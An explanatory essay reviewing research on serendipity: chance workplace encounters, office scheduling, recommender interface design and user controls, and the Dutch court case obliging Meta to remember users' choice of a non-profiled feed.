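- Between people in labs further apart, any fall was too small to be statistically significant.
- Within the same lab, new weak ties increased, probably because people now emailed questions they used to ask in person.

People in neighbouring labs are the most likely to meet by accident, while a general drop in researchers' energy or interest should have affected distant labs too.

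The long-run loss is less certain than the immediate one. Carmody and colleagues estimate that the network lost more than 4,800 weak ties over the 18 months because of the closure, or fewer than two per person. For new weak ties alone, the cumulative estimate was also a loss, but plausible values ranged from a large loss to a substantial gain.

When MIT reopened in September 2021, many labs brought people in for at most three days a week. Weak ties rose more sharply than they had at the start of the previous autumn, and a larger share of new ties were between people who worked near each other. But the total number of new ties was no higher than the researchers would have expected from the previous year, and they call the recovery partial.

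Yang and colleagues had earlier found that information workers communicated differently after they were sent home. Carmody and colleagues point out that the data for that study came from several campuses across the United States, which makes it hard to link the changes to physical distance. Their own email logs record that two people were in touch, but miss corridor conversations that nobody followed up by email and friendships that moved to video calls. The logs also can't be used to tell whether the lost ties would have been worth having.

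### Whether chance meetings spread ideas

Economists have tried to measure the value of chance meetings by tracking how knowledge moves between companies. *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (Atkin, Chen and Popov, 2022) used smartphone location data to detect meetings between people who worked at different establishments in Silicon Valley. The study tracked 425,000 phones, according to UCLA Anderson Review. It then checked whether companies whose workers met more often also cited each other more.

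Companies arrange meetings with those they want to learn from, so a correlation between meetings and citations would prove little. To isolate the effect of unplanned meetings, Atkin and colleagues used meetings between workers at neighbouring companies in unconnected industries. Suppose a chip designer has a dental supplier next door, and a software company across town has a law firm next door. The dental supplier and the law firm have no business with each other, so if their workers often turn up in the same place, the reason is probably the local cafés and roads. Workers at the chip designer and the software company use the same cafés and roads, so they probably cross paths more often too. If these two companies also cite each other more, the unplanned meetings may be the reason.

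With this method, they found substantial benefits from face-to-face meetings, and their statistical checks suggested that these benefits came from serendipity. This is some of the most direct evidence that chance encounters produce something useful. The finding relies on the assumption that convenient places raise citations only by bringing people together. Detecting two phones in the same café doesn't prove that their owners spoke, and a citation is only a rough sign that an idea was valuable.

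Vereckey's *New study quantifies the impact of face-to-face interactions on innovation* goes further than the research when it presents the result as evidence that working in an office boosts innovation. Atkin and colleagues measured meetings between people from different establishments, which an employee who works from home could in principle have at a café near her house. They didn't compare people who work in offices with people who don't.

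In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied 251 startups at a large American co-working hub. The startups did not choose their offices, so already having something in common was not why they became neighbours. A startup was more likely to adopt a web technology if one close by already used it. The effect faded quickly with distance, and startups more than 20 metres apart influenced each other no more than startups on different floors.

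Social contact seems to have been the main reason. In *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, Roche and colleagues report that neighbours were the most likely to go to the hub's social events together. Technologies spread most between startups that socialized but were otherwise dissimilar. Startups surrounded by a moderate variety of others performed better, but only if they socialized.

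This complicates the contrast between a schedule and a chance meeting, because people who attend a scheduled social event meet others they had no plan to meet. A tool that declined such events for Ines because they clashed with focused work would reduce her chance contacts, while one that reminded her to go could increase them. The startups' choices are also weak evidence of whether they gained from what they copied, since a company can adopt a fashionable technology it doesn't need.

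### Choosing office days

The studies of MIT, Silicon Valley and the co-working hub measured the effects of physical proximity, but none tested a scheduling tool. A tool that decides which days people come to the office also decides who is near whom. If two neighbouring teams each worked in the office two days a week, for example, a tool could make chance meetings between them more likely by giving them the same days, or less likely by giving them different days.

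| How people choose their days | Days shared with a given teammate | Days shared with a given person next door |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A tool gives each team its own two days | 2 | 0 |
| A tool gives both teams the same two days | 2 | 2 |

(The 0.8 is 5 × 2/5 × 2/5, because each person has a two-in-five chance of being in on each of the five days.) A company that wanted to save desks and help teams work together would choose the second arrangement. This would more than double the time teammates spend together but end all contact with the team next door. Those were the contacts that suffered at MIT when people began working from home. The third arrangement is better for chance meetings than leaving people to choose at random, but it needs twice as many desks as the second, and crowded rooms have drawbacks too.

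A company with many such pairs of teams could test all three arrangements by randomly assigning each pair to one of them for six months. It would have to assign whole pairs rather than individuals, because one person's days in the office affect everyone who might run into her. To test calendar tools, a company could randomly assign departments to keep their usual methods, use a tool that only minimizes clashes and gaps, or use one that also leaves a few hours open and introduces people from different teams.

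In both tests, the researchers could count new email contacts between people who had no mutual contacts, as Carmody and colleagues did. They would also need to ask people which meetings they were glad of and, some months later, whether anything had come of them. They should ask the first question on the day of the meeting, because people soon remember a conversation as less pleasant than it was.

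## Interface design, user control and legal choice

A service can change what people come across without changing its ranking algorithm. It can rearrange the screen, give users a control, or offer a feed that ignores their past behaviour, an option EU law now requires the largest platforms to provide. Critics object that because these measures are planned, the surprises they produce aren't serendipity.

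### Planning the unplanned

Annelien Smets, who worked on the Belgian interviews and the Serendiptionnaire, answers this objection in *Intended, afforded, and experienced serendipity* (2025). If accident is part of what the word means, critics say, then "planning the unplanned" is a contradiction. Smets replies that the word covers three different things:

- **Intended serendipity:** what the designer hopes to achieve, and for whom.
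- **Afforded serendipity:** the features of the system that make unplanned finds possible.
- **Experienced serendipity:** what happens when a user comes across something interesting without having planned to.

A discovery can happen by chance for the user even if someone else planned for it. A librarian might leave a book about poisonous plants on a table, hoping that somebody will pick it up. A visitor who came in for a tax guide and notices the plant book has still found it by accident, because she wasn't looking for it.

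This answers the charge of contradiction, but Smets admits that almost anything could then count as a design for serendipity if its designer says so. A music service might show people unfamiliar artists purely to keep them subscribed. They could still make real finds, but the service would have a reason to make them feel they were discovering music whether or not they were. Smets wants designers to compare what they intended with what users report, and to agree on "guardrails" similar to technical safety standards, though she doesn't say what these should be.

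The reply is harder to defend when the user knows somebody selected the surprise. *Delivering Serendipity* (Kim, Affonso and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with films, music and other products. People enjoyed a film or song more when it came at random from a set the researchers had picked than when they chose one themselves. They also enjoyed a trailer more if the researchers described it as a random pick from 100 options instead of 10. But when people knew a marketer was selecting the options, they felt less serendipity and enjoyed the product less.

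The drop in felt serendipity is partly a matter of definition, because Kim and colleagues count crediting chance as part of the feeling. But enjoyment, which doesn't depend on that definition, also dropped, so knowing about the selection does seem to make the experience worse.

An item can still feel serendipitous to someone who knows that software selected it. Binst and colleagues began their interviews by checking whether people understood what recommender systems do, and explained it if they didn't, so everyone who then described a serendipitous find knew that software had selected it, though some may have learned this only afterwards. In their account, an item feels unexpected when the user can't see why it appeared. People can know that a system chose a song without knowing why it chose that one. An item that is hard to find alone can also feel fortuitous even if the reason it appeared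 is obvious, as it did for one new wave fan who had asked Spotify for songs like one he already loved.

Smets's reply therefore works best for discoveries that people value because they couldn't have made them without help, and less well for those whose appeal depends on luck.

Kim and colleagues advise companies not to tell customers that a product was selected for them. This would preserve the feeling of a chance discovery by hiding the company's role, which is uncomfortably close to the manipulation Smets wants to prevent. It would be more honest to pick 100 songs that might suit Ines, draw one at random, and tell her how it was chosen. Knowing who picked the 100 songs might still spoil some of the fun. Crediting chance is also risky, because people in the experiments judged a bad surprise more harshly when they attributed it to chance.

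### What a library shelf can teach a screen

Designers can only make chance discoveries more likely, and they need to know which features do so. *Serendipity in Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* (Smets, Michiels and colleagues, 2022) lists 24 candidate features in a "feature repository" organized around affordances, meaning what an environment makes possible for a particular user. A cat door, for example, lets a cat through but not a person.

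Their scheme comes from co-author Lennart Björneborn, who has studied how people come across things in libraries. It has three main affordances.

| Affordance | What it means | In a library | On a screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversifiability | The contents are varied and mixed together | Broad sections such as "American literature", and books that other visitors have left lying around | Tags and reviews written by other users |
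| Traversability | People can move around easily and wander off course | A floor plan that isn't a grid | Links from one film to others with the same actor |
| Sensoriability | Things catch the eye | Covers facing outwards on tilted shelves | Large pictures and trailers |

The shelving example shows that chance discoveries depend on how items are displayed as well as which items an algorithm selects. Readers are more likely to find a book by chance when its front cover is showing than when only its spine is, even if the librarian hasn't changed the selection. Similarly, a service could recommend the desert blues song to Ines but put it eleventh in a plain text list, where she might miss it.

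Some interface features may make chance discoveries less likely. Smets and colleagues suggest that a list of breaking news or bestsellers can draw attention away from less obvious items nearby, and that designers could test moving it to the bottom of the page.

The repository is a list of hypotheses about which features help. It includes search engines and autocompletion as well as ordinary headings and menus, so it is hard to think of a website that lacks most of them. The researchers acknowledge that some features may not help at all, and they propose a test. Participants would look for books for a book club on a site with one feature switched on or off. They would put books for the club on one list and any others they liked on a second list, which the researchers would email to them afterwards. The second list should capture finds unrelated to the task, and the researchers would ask participants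 whether each book on it was unplanned and interesting.

They recommend not telling participants what the experiment is about. In an earlier study they cite, people who had been thinking about serendipity beforehand were less likely to wander from their task. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a tab labelled "Discover something unexpected" could slightly discourage the wandering it is meant to encourage.

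### Trials with books and films

In an experiment reported in *Navigating Serendipity*, Nalis, Sippl and colleagues (2024) changed the design of a book recommender and asked users how much they trusted it and its individual suggestions. They expected trust to matter because people have to take an unfamiliar suggestion partly on faith. The new design didn't significantly increase trust, but users gave books they hadn't known before higher ratings for serendipity. So design can affect how people experience an unfamiliar book, probably through something other than trust.

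The other experiment follows the book club design closely. In *RecField*, Oku (2026) built a website where people arrange films on a large canvas and draw coloured zones around those that belong together. The site finds features that all the films in a zone share, such as a director, series, studio, actor, composer or combination of genres, and lists other films with each feature. If someone puts *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbour Totoro* in a zone, they get separate lists for the director Hayao Miyazaki, the composer Joe Hisaishi and Studio Ghibli. Adding *Grave of the Fireflies*, which has a different director and composer, removes the first two lists and leaves the studio list.

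Oku recruited participants through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and randomly assigned 80 of them to a version with these lists or one without. Fifty-seven finished, 29 with the lists and 28 without. They spent about ten minutes building a profile of films that interested them, marked favourites along the way, and then rated up to five favourites each. The film site held 11,715 films, all popular.

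| Average rating out of 5 | With lists | Without lists | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I sometimes come across unexpected films here | 3.59 | 3.07 | No |
| It is easy to organize films here | 3.69 | 3.85 | No |
| Being shown this film made me want to watch it | 4.02 | 3.61 | Yes |
| Discovering this film broadened my preferences | 3.16 | 2.61 | Yes |
| I would not normally discover this type of film | 2.07 | 1.80 | No |
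| I am glad I discovered this film | 3.63 | 3.32 | No |

The first two ratings are for the whole site and the others are for individual films. The lists seem to have made people like their favourites more without making those favourites more surprising. This makes sense, since each list had a label explaining why the films were there, and the task encouraged people to collect films they already knew.

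Only 15 (14 percent) of the 108 favourites rated by people in the first group came directly from a recommendation list. When Oku left those out, the two significant differences barely changed. The suggested explanation is that the lists reminded people of other films, which they then searched for or reconsidered. If so, a company that counts only clicks on recommended items would miss most of its recommender's benefit.

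The evidence for this is weak. The 198 ratings came from 55 people, and Oku treated them as independent, although one enthusiastic participant could supply five high scores. This makes the differences look more certain than they are. The question about being shown a film also suits the group with lists better, because people without them saw only films they had looked for. And that group's favourites included more films they hadn't yet watched, which could partly explain why they were keener to watch them.

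### Sliders, resets and prompts

A service can also let users decide how much surprise they want. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024), Stray, Halevy and colleagues define control broadly as users' ability to select what they see and how far it is personalized, and to understand how the service makes its choices. They distinguish feeling in control from being in control.

The usual controls help with discovery to different degrees. With a topic slider, Ines can ask for more jazz and less folk, but she can't ask for desert blues if she doesn't know it exists. A reset deletes what the service has learned about her, but if she keeps playing folk, the service will soon learn the same thing again. A written prompt, such as "guitar music from countries I've never listened to", is more promising because she can describe a gap in her knowledge without naming what would fill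 it. Walpole wouldn't have called the result serendipity, because she would be looking for something new, but it could still count as serendipity on the Serendiptionnaire.

These controls matter only if people use them, and most apparently don't. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy paper on feeds, *Long-Term User Value* (2025), reports that only a fraction of users typically adopt them, but gives no figure. Stray and colleagues list "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on large platforms, also lacked good numbers. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026), it invited bids in August 2025 for research into how often users adjust their recommendations or switch to a version without profiling.

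Low use of a control is hard to interpret. People may be happy with what they already get, or they may not know the control exists. They may also have tried it and found that the setting didn't last, as Facebook and Instagram users did until a Dutch court intervened.

Low use also limits a control's effect across a whole population. If 4 percent of users switch to a broader feed and each sees 10 percent more unfamiliar subjects, the average over all users rises by 0.4 percent. A study of the average would probably miss this increase, even if the change mattered a great deal to those who switched.

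### The right to a feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a legal right to some of these controls. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, it must let users switch between them at any time, directly from where the feed appears. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to infer, for example, a person's interests or behaviour. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that smaller platforms don't have to offer such a version.

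Meta offered a feed not based on profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but it was hard to find. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever the user closed them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 and later sued Meta in Amsterdam.

On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom against Meta. It found that making people repeat their choice every time they opened the app caused "choice fatigue" and undermined their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to remember each Dutch user's choice and to make the option easy to reach on pages where it wasn't. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day of delay after the first two weeks, up to €5 million.

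Bits of Freedom had asked for an urgent ruling because the Netherlands was about to hold a parliamentary election. According to Fabbri, Meta argued both that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. The day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year.

Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), decided on 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance. By then Meta no longer disputed in the appeal that it had broken the law, but said it would dispute this in full proceedings. In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.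 In August, Bits of Freedom wrote in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that it had spent months checking whether Meta's apps complied with the order.

The case offers an unusual chance to learn how much a control's design matters. Dutch users have had a lasting choice of feed since January, while the feed in the rest of the EU has not changed. About 4 percent of users were due to keep the old version until mid-March while Meta fixed bugs. If Meta picked that 4 percent more or less at random and published the figures, researchers could see how many more people leave the profiled feed when their choice lasts. Fabbri still treats it as an open question whether people will use the control at all.

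### Chronological feeds and discovery

The judges wanted to protect people's freedom to gather information as they choose. They didn't claim that people would discover more, and there are good reasons to think many wouldn't.

Bits of Freedom's *Finally, something to choose from again on Instagram and Facebook* (2026) describes the alternative as a feed of posts from friends and organizations the user follows, newest first. If the 40 accounts Ines follows post only about folk, she will see only folk, whereas a profiled feed can show her a stranger's post about a Malian guitarist. The chronological feed would serve her better if one of the 40 had wide interests and the ranking had been hiding that person's odder posts. The effect therefore depends on whom she follows. The experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election didn't measure valued finds, so it didn't settle the question.

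She might also find the chronological version less convenient. DLA Piper points out that it lacked some functions, so users had to return to the profiled version to reach their direct messages. The district court didn't rule on this because Bits of Freedom had made no claim based on it.

Article 38 requires a feed without profiling, and the Dutch order covers a "chronological or otherwise non-profiling-based" one. A platform could therefore comply with something better than a chronological feed, such as a selection by human editors or a random draw from a pool the editors had approved. The random draw would also fit Kim and colleagues' findings about chance, and the platform could fully explain how it worked. A draw from everything on Instagram would be mostly rubbish, so the editors would need good judgment.

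### Asking users what the feed should aim for

Feeds without profiling leave the main recommender unchanged, but other reformers want to change what it optimizes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms aim for "long-term user value", meaning what people want on reflection instead of what they click on in the moment. It considers the preferences users set through controls the best evidence of that value. Where those are missing, platforms can look at which accounts people choose to follow, survey a sample of users, or use the survey to predict how everyone else would have answered.

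A music service could add such a prediction to its ranking like this:

score = (1 − w) × chance of a click + w × chance that she is still glad of it a week later

The company sets the weight w. In the earlier example, the familiar and unfamiliar songs had click probabilities of 0.30 and 0.12. Suppose their predicted chances of lasting gladness are 0.10 and 0.25. With w at 0.5, the familiar song scores higher, at 0.20 against 0.185. With w at 0.6, the unfamiliar song scores higher, at 0.198 against 0.18. A company could therefore give half the weight to its users' considered opinions, say so publicly, and still never play the unfamiliar song.

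The wording of the survey matters just as much. If it asks "Were you satisfied with this session?", a reliable evening of folk music would score well. The service has to ask about discoveries for its objective to include them, and its predictions of people's answers may be poor, because both logs and language models have only weakly tracked people's own ratings of serendipity.

The institute also suggests surveying people about regret, as an outside check on whether a platform serves them well. Such surveys would detect wasted evenings and compulsive scrolling, but they could penalize exploration. People can regret watching a bad film the service recommended, but they can't regret missing a good one they never heard about, so cautious recommendations will tend to score better than they should.

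A long-term holdout group avoids that problem. This group keeps the old objective while everyone else gets the new one, and the company compares how many finds each group reports. Suppose 6 percent of the holdout group and 7 percent of other users had a valued find in the past month. A survey would need roughly 9,500 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is a small sample for a service with millions of users, but the company would have to keep the test running for long enough. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, still list optimizing for long-term outcomes as an open problem.

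### Public-service measures

Some aims can't be reduced to what each user wants. Stray and colleagues compiled a list of values for recommenders from earlier research and a workshop of about 40 people from universities, companies and civil society groups. The list includes diversity, personal growth, inspiration and civic engagement. It doesn't include serendipity, although serendipity could contribute to all four. Stray and colleagues warn that such values often conflict with each other and between groups of people. For example, a viewer may find entertaining content satisfying tonight but benefit more later from informative content.

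Public broadcasters have an interest in these aims, and Smets reports that some are building recommenders meant to widen what their audiences watch and hear. They may need measures that a commercial service would ignore. Imagine two stations where desert blues makes up 1 percent of all listening. At one, 1 percent of the audience plays nothing else, while at the other, everyone hears one desert blues song in every hundred. Total listening is equally diverse at both, but only the second station has introduced its whole audience to the music. A broadcaster that cares about shared culture should therefore count how many people come across each kind of work, as well as how much of it the station plays, although this would still measure exposure rather than discovery.

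### The cost of surprises

All these proposals disadvantage people who don't want surprises. Smets describes a bookshop laid out to help customers discover new books and ideas. The layout worked so well that it became nearly impossible to find "anything you already wanted". She also cites research in which too many unplanned encounters led people to return to searching for specific things.

The time it takes to find something valuable by chance depends heavily on the medium. Suppose one unfamiliar item in 50 is a valuable find. Ines would spend about 17 minutes per find if she gave each song 20 seconds, and more than eight hours if she gave each film ten minutes.

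A more surprising feed wouldn't necessarily be easier to put down, because the hope that something wonderful might be further down can also waste people's time. Binst and colleagues interviewed one person who had made several finds he valued on social media, but who also described lying on the sofa after too much scrolling, feeling like a "couch potato" and wondering what he was doing with his life. In preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026, the Commission said that highly personalized recommendations, among other features, fed the urge to keep scrolling.

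A designer who gives listeners less folk than they ask for, in order to broaden their tastes for their own good, is being paternalistic. Someone who plays the same ten albums after work may have thought about it carefully and want exactly that. Defenders of this approach can fairly reply that ranking by clicks is also a decision made for users without their agreement. That is a reason to ask users what they want, but it doesn't entitle the designer to substitute another preference they never expressed.

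The objection is much weaker when the surprises are easy to avoid. The bookshop's mistake was to arrange every shelf for surprise. It could have kept its tables of unexpected books and shelved the rest alphabetically. Similarly, a music service can put unfamiliar songs in a separate row and leave Ines's playlists unchanged.
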